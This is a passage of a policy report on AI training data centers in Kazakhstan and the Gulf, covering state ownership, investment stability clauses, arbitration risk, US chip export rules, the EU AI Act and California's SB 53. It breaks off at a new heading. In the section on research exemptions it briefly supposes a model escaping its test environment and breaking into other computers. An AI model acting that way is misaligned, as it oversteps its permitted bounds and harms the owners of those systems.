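The government also has a stake in the project because it has promised the data centers cheap electricity. Running constantly, the first phase would use about 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $67 million at the advertised price. Kazakhstan consumed 124.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 but generated 123.1 billion, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan's Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions*. The energy ministry does not expect a stable surplus until 2029, and the large new plant at Ekibastuz will start up in stages from 2029 to 2032. Zhakyp Khairushev of the national chamber of entrepreneurs told Orda.kz that households and existing businesses should not have to pay for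 the network and backup power that the data centers need. If power runs short in 2028, the government will have to choose between supplying residents and supplying the data centers.

### How the Gulf states hold their stakes

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt project that the two governments announced in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, an Emirati AI company, as leader of the consortium. G42's subsidiary Khazna builds the data centers. King & Spalding list OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, and MGX, an Emirati technology investor, among the Stargate partners. The state investment company Mubadala backs both G42 and MGX, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025).

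Family ties make the conflict of interest sharper than these holdings suggest. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Reuters, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The new federal authority for AI and data would need unusual independence to order his company to admit inspectors.

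The war with Iran has given the UAE further reasons for secrecy. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the country, and Iran later threatened Stargate. Reuters' sources say officials now plan to spread most of the campus over several sites and put some of it underground, and are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. A civilian inspector would have more trouble entering a bunker that also holds military data than an ordinary commercial hall.

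Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up HUMAIN in May 2025 and is its majority owner. The state oil company Aramco holds a large minority stake. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund, HUMAIN, and the board of SDAIA, the data and AI regulator, so a dispute between HUMAIN and SDAIA would end up with him.

Both Gulf companies are looking for outside money. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that HUMAIN wants to list its shares by 2029 and that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to keep its access to American chips. New owners would dilute the state's interest as a shareholder, but foreign shareholders could sue over a costly new rule, so the conflict might change form without getting much smaller.

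HUMAIN also plans to use its money to secure customers. Its chief executive says its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the country. A start-up that depends on HUMAIN for capital would find it harder to leave because of a Saudi rule, though HUMAIN would also lose if the rule hurt the start-up.

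The table compares the three hosts as of early December 2026.

| | Kazakhstan | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked company | KT-Telecom, through Kazakhtelecom | G42 and Khazna; MGX | HUMAIN |
| Likely enforcer of AI or data rules | AI ministry | Federal authority for AI and data | SDAIA |
| Target | 1 GW by 2029 | 5 GW | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |
| Progress | 304 MW in construction | 200 MW built | 100 MW begun at Oxagon on the Red Sea; 100 MW in Riyadh out to tender |
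| In operation | None at Ekibastuz | None yet reported at the campus | 467 MW in the whole country in early 2026, including ordinary data centers |

The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are only now entering commissioning, the testing stage before use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna is about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). At full size, the Abu Dhabi project could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

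Saudi Arabia's 467 megawatts covers every kind of data center and does not show how much HUMAIN runs. The company's two projects in the table come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that HUMAIN also plans 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer it does not name.

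No data center has yet been reported in operation at Ekibastuz or the Abu Dhabi campus, so the contracts the governments are signing now are better evidence than the regulators' enforcement records.

### What a stability promise protects

A stability promise is a state's commitment that later changes in its law will not worsen an investor's position. Investors in mines and oil fields have long asked for such promises because they spend the money first and earn it back over decades. The same reasoning applies to a data center planned to last 20 years.

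KT-Telecom describes the campus as operating under an investment agreement with the government, but neither side appears to have published the text. The government has published a standard form, though, in Kazakhstan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Rules for Conclusion, Amendment and Termination of Investment Agreements* (2023). It shows what such an agreement could contain. The main terms, as they stood in October 2025, were these:

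| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Minimum size | 7.5 million monthly calculation indices, about $70 million in 2026 |
| Stability | The agreement's provisions stay in force for 25 years despite changes in Kazakh law, except where a ratified treaty requires otherwise or both sides agree to amend |
| Confidentiality | Neither side may disclose the contents without the other's written consent, apart from listed exceptions such as court cases and state bodies |
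| Inspection | The ministry that signs may visit the site to check progress against the investment schedule |
| Disputes | After two months of talks, the AIFC court or arbitration center, Kazakh courts, or another arbitration that the parties choose |

The confidentiality clause helps explain why the Ekibastuz agreement is hard to find. Unlike Kazakhstan's AI law, the inspection clause gives officials a right to enter a data center, but only to check whether the investor has spent what it promised. The ministry for the sector negotiates, signs and monitors the agreement, so the AI ministry would probably sign for a data center. It would then be a party to a contract that might limit its own powers.

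The promise freezes only the provisions of the agreement, and the standard form deals mostly with spending, tax and training of local staff. A new duty to test AI models would not contradict any of those provisions. An investor would have a much better argument against that duty if its agreement repeated KT-Telecom's broader phrase about regulatory conditions, so the exact wording matters more than the 25 years.

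Article 276 of Kazakhstan's Entrepreneurial Code, *Guarantee of legal protection of investors' activities*, also has exceptions. It guarantees the terms of the state's agreements with investors, but does not cover changes to laws that protect national security, public order, public health or morals. A duty to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon should qualify as an exception, but a yearly audit fee probably would not. Because the exception refers to changes in laws, an investor might argue that a ministerial order is not enough. The rules on investment agreements rest on a different article of the code and have a shorter list of exceptions, so the investor could also argue that only that list applies.

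Under Article 276, officials also need a prosecutor's approval before they inspect an investor on the state's register of investors. This may cause only a short delay, but the ministry has to persuade one more official.

Some of these terms may have changed, because a new investment regime began on 1 January 2026. Unicase's *New Investment Incentives Model In Kazakhstan* (2026) describes tax incentives that last at most 10 years. Companies that commit about $700 million over eight years can also get 10 years of stable tax law. The law firm's account does not mention the 25-year guarantee, so an evaluator should check whether it is still in the current code. If the 10-year limit applies at Ekibastuz, the zero tax rates would end halfway through the campus's planned life.

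### How arbitration could make a later safety rule costly

Suppose a foreign developer builds its own data center at Ekibastuz under an agreement that promises stable regulatory conditions, and fills it with 100,000 chips. In 2030 parliament passes a law that makes developers wait 30 days for the ministry's review before a large training run. The developer keeps its chips idle for the 30 days. At $2 per chip per hour, that time is worth

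100,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $144 million.

The developer claims this sum in talks with the ministry, and after two months it can take the claim to arbitrators. The ministry answers that the law protects national security. If its lawyers see a one in four chance of losing, the expected cost is $36 million, plus legal fees. Ministry officials can collect at most about $1,700 from a large company for breaking the AI law. They may well decide to exempt the developer or advise against the law altogether, and no outsider would see a case. Lawyers call this regulatory chill.

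An American company such as Firebird may also be able to seek arbitration under the investment treaty between the United States and Kazakhstan, in force since 1994. A treaty claim doesn't depend on the wording of a Kazakh contract.

The danger is easy to exaggerate. In 2016 arbitrators rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Uruguay, which had required large health warnings on cigarette packs. They held that a state may change its general laws within its normal power to regulate, at least where it has not promised to keep them stable. That reasoning would protect most safety rules, but it doesn't settle the situation at Ekibastuz, where the operator advertises such a promise. Uruguay also had to defend itself for six years, and a small ministry might not want to risk that even with a good case.

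An evaluator has less information about the Gulf projects because the parties do not appear to have published the contracts behind Stargate UAE or HUMAIN's data centers. Saudi Arabia has published the regulations for its cloud computing special economic zone, which, according to King & Spalding, exempt licensed companies from parts of general commercial law. An evaluator requesting the contracts should ask for the stability clause, its exceptions, the place of arbitration, and any clause that lets a tenant leave or pay less if the law changes.

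### Whether hosts must race to the bottom

Some people argue that countries competing for the same investors have to keep weakening their rules. Each government might prefer that all of them regulate AI training, but expects to lose investors to a neighbor if it acts alone. If they are right, a host state is unlikely to adopt a serious rule on its own.

The argument depends on how much tenants lose by moving. A rule drives away a tenant that cares only about money if

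cost of the rule > advantage of this site over the next best one.

Firebird's planned 100,000 chips would rent for about $1.75 billion a year at $2 an hour each. If Ekibastuz can supply power six months before a rival site, the head start is worth up to $876 million. A safety assessment costing $5 million a year is trivial by comparison. Cheap electricity is also a minor attraction, since 200 megawatts at 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $44 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the rent. But rules that let the state stop a training run for months, or read a developer's trade secrets, could outweigh the head start.

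Competition should therefore put little pressure on reporting duties and much more on powers to interrupt. But governments do not know a tenant's next best offer, and the tenant has no reason to tell them. A minister who overestimates that offer may give up a rule the tenant would have accepted.

Several facts support the pessimists. A developer can copy a finished model to another country in hours and train the next one there. At Ekibastuz, customers that rent space will own their chips, usually the most expensive part of a data center, and could move them abroad. Other states have similar things to offer. King & Spalding describe Oman's AI incentives and special zones, and a Qatari state company's partnership to build AI infrastructure. Some companies can compare host countries from direct experience. According to Interfax's *Amazon, G42 begin taking up places in Kazakhstan's planned Data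 Center Valley* (2026), President Tokayev said in July that both companies had begun taking places there, though neither company's role is public. If so, G42 would be negotiating with the Kazakh government while building a rival campus at home.

On the other side, a finished campus cannot move, and take-or-pay contracts keep a tenant paying for up to 20 years after it takes its chips away. This makes leaving harder for the tenant than for the developers who rent chips from it by the month. It also constrains the state, because Kazakhtelecom has money in the same buildings and the state would share the loss if Firebird's customers left.

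The government has more leverage through its control of land and electricity. At Firebird's 164-megawatt data center, each cent per kilowatt-hour would come to about $14 million a year, more than 8,000 times the largest fine under the AI law. The government approved the preferential tariff, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Holds Meeting on Implementation of the Data Center Valley Project*, so it could have made the discount depend on safety reports. The published offer has no such condition, and a stability clause could prevent the government from adding one after a tenant signs.

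Some hosts attach conditions to data centers. Australia plans a law in 2027 that would make big data centers contribute to new power supply, pay their share of the cost of connecting to the grid, use less power when the grid is strained and avoid wasting water. Orda.kz presents this as a possible model for Kazakhstan. Australia's power and water conditions protect voters who would notice a higher electricity bill. They show that a host can make demands of data centers, but not that any host will make demands about dangerous AI.

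Investors' preference for predictable rules also weakens the argument that states will race to loosen them. Crowell & Moring describe the Gulf states' digital rules as an attempt to offer foreign investors predictability, and say the financial free zones enforce their rules more strictly to keep their international credibility. Qatar's central bank requires banks to get its approval before they use high-risk AI systems. But a foreign developer training a model for export can leave more easily than a bank can, because it has no local customers to lose.

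Predictability also favors a rule only if the state adopts it before investors sign, when they can still allow for the duty in their price. A stability clause is meant to prevent new duties in, say, the fifth year, so adding one that late is more expensive.

The absence of duties on model developers in Kazakhstan and the Gulf does not prove a race. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU required model evaluations by law, and many of those places are not competing for giant data centers. Better evidence would be a rule that a government drafted and then dropped after investors objected. Kazakhstan's abandoned ban on creating fully autonomous systems may be an example, since officials were already courting data center investors while parliament worked on the law. No public record links the dropped ban to those investors, but the committee papers and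 comments on the draft would be the place to look for a link.

The next evidence will come from the campus's second phase. Kazakhstan has preliminary agreements with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid and Firebird for 480 megawatts, and is negotiating with three other companies over 240 more. Together these make up about 70 percent of the planned gigawatt. Until it signs the final contracts, the government can add a duty to report large training runs without breaking a promise to any of these investors.

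## Check which foreign rules bind the data center anyway

Firebird needs permission from two governments to equip its data center at Ekibastuz. Kazakhstan controls the land and the power, but the chips are American, so the United States decides whether Nvidia may ship them. Korzhumbayev reports in *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure* that the project has secured an export authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology. The US export rules constrain a company more than a Kazakh fine of $1,700, which it could easily pay, because it cannot build an AI data center without chips.

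Foreign rules may affect a data center more than the host's copied law does. They come mainly from the country that controls the chips, from the European Union if the tenant sells there, and from the tenant's home country. An evaluator should find out what each set of rules requires, who checks compliance, and what it leaves out, because only the host state can fill those gaps.

### How American export control reaches a foreign data center

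US chip rules apply wherever the chips are made. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the rules cover those chips because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. An exporter has to check where a chip is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Any of these can make a license necessary, so a shipment to a friendly country may still need one if the buyer's parent company is Chinese.

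The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025) reports that the US extended the rules to other countries a year later, including the UAE, because officials feared that intermediaries would pass chips on to China. According to ThePrint, the extension covered parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. In 2024 BIS began letting data centers apply for "Validated End User" status. If US officials were satisfied with a site's security, suppliers could ship to it without a separate license each time.

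In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the rule had three tiers. Close allies were exempt, China and Russia faced very strict controls, and some 150 countries in between, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, faced limits that angered many of them. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that training produces. It would have been the first American rule to restrict moving a finished model out of a foreign data center.

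The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that by July 2026 the government had neither formally rescinded nor replaced the rule. The regulations therefore still contain a worldwide license requirement that officials mostly do not apply. An evaluator who reads the regulations without BIS's guidance will overestimate American control.

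BIS requires licenses for shipments to certain groups of countries. It also requires them for shipments to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that BIS confirmed this second requirement in May 2026, after exporters wondered whether it had lapsed along with the diffusion rule.

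### What Gulf companies promised in return for chips

G42 is the best-documented case of a company changing its conduct to get American chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and that Microsoft gained the right to audit G42's use of its technology. Microsoft says a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal and included commitments on security and on checking customers' identities. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says the Biden administration made G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

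In October 2025, BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to American customers such as Oracle for projects in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 was still waiting for its own licenses. A person who spoke to Semafor for *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* said the company was relying on "gold-standard" security measures to win them. A month later, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that BIS would monitor (Pietsch (2025), *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

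Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture". This monitoring system would show American policymakers who was using G42's chips and let them confirm that the use complied with US export rules. TNW treats the system as already under construction that month, but Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department statement from April saying that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it. An evaluator should ask whether the system now works and whether any Emirati official can see the same data.

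The evidence that the export rules changed conduct is stronger than any such evidence for the host states' own AI rules. G42 removed equipment it had already installed and accepted foreign audits, though Microsoft's money gave it another reason to do so besides the export rules.

However, the published conditions are meant to keep chips and computing time away from China. None requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or report an accident. The full terms are also secret, and CEPA describes BIS, the agency that enforces them, as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can count chips in a hall more easily than find out what thousands of remote customers are computing.

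### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of favored countries that includes India, South Korea and many European states. The official notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), gives license-free access to advanced chips only to listed recipients. The table shows what each recipient needs.

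| Recipient in the UAE | License for advanced chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned companies and government contractors do not share the approval |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud unit | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
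| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies | Yes | They can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days |
| Companies with a Chinese parent | Yes | BIS presumes that it will refuse |

Eastland and King point out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that there is no cap on how many chips the approved recipients can buy. The rule automatically approves the subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but the entry for G42 names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, the G42 company that builds the data centers, is not on the list. It can probably house chips that belong to an approved company, but it would need its own approval to buy them.

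A shipment is license-free only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the list. US regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. An Indian start-up that rents G42's chips over the internet never receives them, so it probably isn't an end user and doesn't need to be on the list. The list controls who owns the chips but has much less effect on who rents them.

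Some limits on renters remain. BIS announced in May 2025 that a supplier may need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that a company based in China or another embargoed country will use its chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The July rule keeps this limit even for approved recipients. Covington advises exporters to investigate customers before shipping. But the limit would not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented chips in Abu Dhabi to train an ordinary commercial chatbot.

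### Why critics objected and how the government answered

The Commerce Department's notice bases the decision on trust and alliance. It describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and says BIS works closely with Emirati authorities to stop diversion. It also cites the UAE's support in the war with Iran, its role as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

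Chris McGuire, a former official under Trump and Biden, warned that the UAE would become one of the world's most important computing hubs and "a backdoor for China". He added that large sales abroad would worsen the US shortage of AI chips. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the UAE is the only country in its new group that is outside the multilateral export control agreements. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

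Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify. Part of the objection is that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a Trump family company, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, had also bought 49 percent of that family business shortly before the president took office. Helberg denied a connection and said the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

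The disagreement over China depends on how someone would misuse the chips. If someone moved thousands of them out of Abu Dhabi, an inspector could count the empty racks. Renting them over the internet would leave every chip in place, so only records of customers and their work would show it. G42's monitoring system is therefore a better answer to McGuire than any hardware inventory, if it works and American officials look at it.

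The rule also changed how Washington can apply pressure. Under the old system, BIS could attach conditions to every license and refuse the next one if G42 broke them. Approved companies no longer need licenses, so the pressure now comes from the threat of losing approval. G42 could lose its approval on a set date, which helps explain its talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The eight American companies face no such date, although BIS could amend the list.

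Some American analysts wanted to use that pressure for more than keeping chips from China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States could make continued access depend on further commitments from Gulf governments, since nobody else can supply advanced chips at scale. By the same logic, Washington could make access depend on tenants testing their models before release. It has not published such a condition, which would work only while American chips remain clearly better than the alternatives.

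### What Kazakhstan's chips need

The July rule doesn't help Kazakhstan, which has long been in group D:1, one of the groups for which BIS still requires licenses. Firebird's need for an authorization suggests that Kazakhstan remains there. AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that the license covers 45,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Firebird plans for 100,000, so it will need permission for another 55,000. The licensed chips alone are enough to train a very large model. At the slower 16-bit speed used earlier, they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

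BIS has not published the conditions of the Kazakh license, but Firebird's earlier project in Armenia may indicate what they are. OC Media, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Armenian data center would reserve 20 percent of its capacity for domestic companies and sell the other 80 percent to American firms. If Ekibastuz had the same split, companies that already answer to American law would do most of the computing there, and Kazakh start-ups would share the remaining fifth. An evaluator should ask Firebird and the ministry whether the project has such a split, whether Firebird must check its customers, and whether BIS may inspect the site.

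The license covers only Firebird's project, not the whole campus. Each customer that installs its own chips in KT-Telecom's halls would need permission to bring in advanced American hardware. A customer with a Chinese parent would face a presumption of refusal under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register. That rule opened case-by-case review for sales of somewhat less powerful chips to China but kept the presumption against Chinese companies elsewhere, so such a company might get a chip more easily in Shanghai than in Ekibastuz.

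### The EU's power over models trained elsewhere

The European Union's influence comes from its market, not from control over chips. A developer that trains a general-purpose model at Ekibastuz and sells it in Germany therefore has the same duties as one that trains in Finland.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties against providers. It can demand documents and, if they don't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself, request access to the model or its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already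 on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

Losing the European market would cost most large tenants more than the fine. If the tenant in the earlier example earned a fifth of its $10 billion turnover in Europe, an order to withdraw its models there would put $2 billion a year at risk, while the maximum fine would be $300 million. A developer with no European customers faces neither loss.

The Commission cannot send inspectors into a data center in Kazakhstan, so it has to rely on what the provider hands over and on its own tests of the model. But the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model's physical infrastructure. In a rented hall, the provider can do this only through its contract with the operator. The provider might require KT-Telecom to keep a log of visitors, limit who can touch the servers and report a break-in within a day. KT-Telecom would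 then have contractual duties that come from the AI Act, even though the Act does not bind it.

Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, call this contractual exposure and distinguish it from direct legal duties. In their study of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, they expect EU customers to pass requirements on to foreign suppliers through questionnaires, audit clauses and incident-notification terms. It is a desk study based on legal texts and experience with data protection, so it shows how these clauses could arise but not how common they are. An evaluator could check for them by asking an operator for its standard lease.

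Okoro and Radeljić also discuss the Act's rule on output, which applies to systems even if nobody sells them in Europe. One of their examples is a credit score that an African company produces and a European lender relies on. The rule would also cover a score computed at Ekibastuz for a bank in Slovakia, although the high-risk duties for credit do not begin until December 2027. It is unsettled what counts as "using" an output in the EU, but few lawyers would expect the Act to apply if a Kazakh firm wrote a report with AI and one copy reached a reader in Paris.

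### Whether testing before release counts as research

The hardest question for a training site is how much the Act covers before a model goes on sale. A developer could cite the exclusion for research, testing and development to argue that nothing it does at Ekibastuz concerns the Commission until release. Under this reading, the Act would not apply even if a model escaped from its test environment and broke into someone else's computers.

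The Act's text gives the Commission grounds to apply it before a model is released. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, which can happen during training. This duty would make little sense if the Act applied only after release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accordingly treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

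The exclusion's exception for testing in real-world conditions fits a planned trial with real users well but an accident badly, because a developer that tried to keep a model in a sealed environment did not intend to test it in the real world.

For a model that later goes on sale in Europe, the research argument probably fails in the end, because the provider must then account for risks that arose during development. The argument still delays enforcement, since the Commission has little to act on before the sale. It is much stronger for a model that the developer uses only inside the company, for instance to write software or run experiments, because no sale ever ends the research phase. Such a model could nevertheless be more capable than anything the developer offers to the public. The question is still open because the Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old.

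### The tenant's home law and its own promises

California's SB 53 closes part of this gap for American developers. Its definition of a frontier developer counts all the computation a company uses or intends to use for a model, wherever the chips are. A developer that trained above 10^26 operations at Ekibastuz would have the same duties as one that trained in Texas. The law also covers models that never go on sale. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

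California's SB 53 also gives legal force to a company's own promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before anyone required them to. The law requires large developers to have a framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if a company does not follow its framework.

This part of home law may affect the building itself. Suppose a company promises in its framework to keep its most capable models only in facilities that can withstand a well-funded criminal group. If the hall at Ekibastuz has ordinary commercial locks, the company must improve the security, train elsewhere, or break its promise. Moving abroad is less likely to weaken the tests for dangerous abilities, since engineers can run them wherever they have the finished model file.

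SB 53 also has weaknesses. The company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million equals about five hours' rent for the 100,000-chip cluster. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights from a Kazakh data center as a critical safety incident only if the theft led to death or injury. A developer also has no duties for models trained with less than 10^26 operations, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models were, unless another of its models brings it within the law.

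EU law only partly covers what European developers do abroad. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply when the models are sold in the EU, so a French company that trained at Ekibastuz and sold only in Asia would not have them. The GDPR, by contrast, covers what a company established in the EU does with personal data, wherever the processing happens, so France's data protection authority could question the French company about the names and addresses in its training text. The company would also need legal safeguards before sending personal data from Europe to Kazakhstan, because Kazakhstan has no adequacy decision. But the GDPR concerns privacy, and a training run could comply with it fully and still produce a model that helps people build weapons.

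China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research and development that doesn't lead to such a service. Providers must register their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China and assess their security, and much of that assessment concerns forbidden content. Separate data laws can require government clearance before a company sends personal information or data of national importance abroad, which would affect a Chinese developer that wanted to move its training data to Kazakhstan. TNW reports that China has also been considering export controls on its own models and chips, which could add another obligation when the developer exports the finished model.

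### What remains for three developers at the same site

The table compares an American, a European and a Chinese developer that each rent the same Firebird chips at Ekibastuz. Each has more than $500 million in revenue and trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The American company does business in California, and nobody enforces Kazakh law.

| | US developer | European developer | Chinese developer |
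|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the chips | Open, on the terms of Firebird's license | Open, on the same terms | Doubtful: the license may exclude it, and weapons or military-intelligence work may need a separate one |
| Duties if it sells the model in the EU | Documentation, risk assessment, incident reports and security under the AI Act, plus the California duties below | The same AI Act duties, plus the GDPR | The same AI Act duties |
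| Duties if it sells only outside the EU | Published framework, report on each new model and incident reports under SB 53 | GDPR on personal data | Registration and security assessment if it sells to the public in China; otherwise only data export rules |
| Duties if it never releases the model | Framework and summaries of internal risk under SB 53 | GDPR on personal data | Data export rules |
| Main outside checker | California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services; the Commission if it sells in the EU | Data protection authorities; the Commission if it sells in the EU | Cyberspace Administration of China; the Commission if it sells in the EU |

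Of the three developers, only the American one would still have safety duties if it never sold in Europe. This gap is mostly theoretical for the European developer, since a company of that size would hardly give up its home market, but it is real for the Chinese developer. A Chinese company that trained at Ekibastuz and sold only in Indonesia, for example, would face no foreign check on the model's dangerous abilities. The strongest American control over such a company is to deny it the chips. If the company got them anyway, through a lax license or a front company, BIS would have no further rules on how it should test the model.

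An evaluator therefore needs to know the mix of tenants. If Ekibastuz follows the Armenian pattern, American firms will use most of the capacity, and the first column will apply to most of the computing. Until Firebird or Kazakhtelecom names the customers, an evaluator cannot tell which column applies.

The table needs a date because other governments can change every cell without asking Kazakhstan. Washington changed its rules on chip exports to the Gulf in 2023, twice in 2025 and again in 2026. New York's RAISE Act will add obligations to the American column on 1 January 2027, and the approvals for G42 and Core42 are due to expire three months later.

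None of these foreign rules does much to protect people in the host state. Suppose a Kazakh bank runs its lending software on chips at Ekibastuz and refuses a woman in Pavlodar a loan because of an error in its data. BIS's rules cover only where the chips went, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 covers a Kazakh bank's decisions about Kazakh customers. Her best option is to use her right to object under Kazakhstan's own data law.

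## Design rules that a small regulator can enforce

No foreign regulator will check the bank software that refused the woman in Pavlodar a loan, and none is required to tell Kazakhstan what a tenant trains at Ekibastuz. A ministry that wants to deal with both problems has few inspectors, so it has to decide whom to regulate, who is responsible for each duty, what the state can take away from an offender, and which checks to leave to others.

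### Choose a few sectors and the data centers

A general AI law covers every company that uses AI, so it also applies to harmful uses in industries that lawmakers overlooked. But a regulator then has to supervise every company, and all of them have a reason to object. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) describes how India's technology ministry told companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected.

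Chowdhury and Das recommend starting with two or three sectors. This is one of four foundations that they want poorer countries to lay before anything else:

- **Connected government data.** If the company register, the tax register and the electricity meters share company numbers, one official can find out in an hour who owns a tenant and how much power it uses.
- **One well-funded regulator with real authority.** Bangladesh's seven proposed bodies would compete for the same few specialists.
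- **Training for civil servants before the state uses AI.** An official who cannot read a test report has to accept whatever the vendor says about it.
- **A focus on two or three sectors.** Rwanda's policy concentrates on problems such as access to healthcare and farm productivity.

In Kazakhstan, lending and medicine are the obvious sectors to start with. Both already have a supervisor, use a lot of AI, and affect people who are likely to complain. Existing law can also be powerful without an AI statute. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million for violating local data protection law.

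Larger states can combine the second foundation with using existing supervisors, though the two seem to conflict. Bank and health supervisors keep their own cases, while one central unit employs the technical staff and lends them out. The Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people, chose not to create an AI regulator and plan to equip their financial regulator and ombudsman instead, according to Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit*. Okoro and Radeljić found that existing rules in four African countries leave some AI questions open, including which company is responsible when a bank buys its software from a vendor. A short general rule could settle the vendor question by requiring the bank to get the vendor's test records before it uses the product.

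A sector approach misses harm outside the covered sectors, for example in hiring. General bans and labeling duties can stay in force as a backstop, because they require little work from the regulator until someone complains.

The data centers belong on the list as well. Schwab and colleagues argue that states without a leading developer cannot regulate at the stage when a developer creates a model. But a state that hosts a training cluster is a partial exception, because it controls the building where the developer creates the model, even though it has no authority over the developer's head office.

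### Put the first duty on the operator

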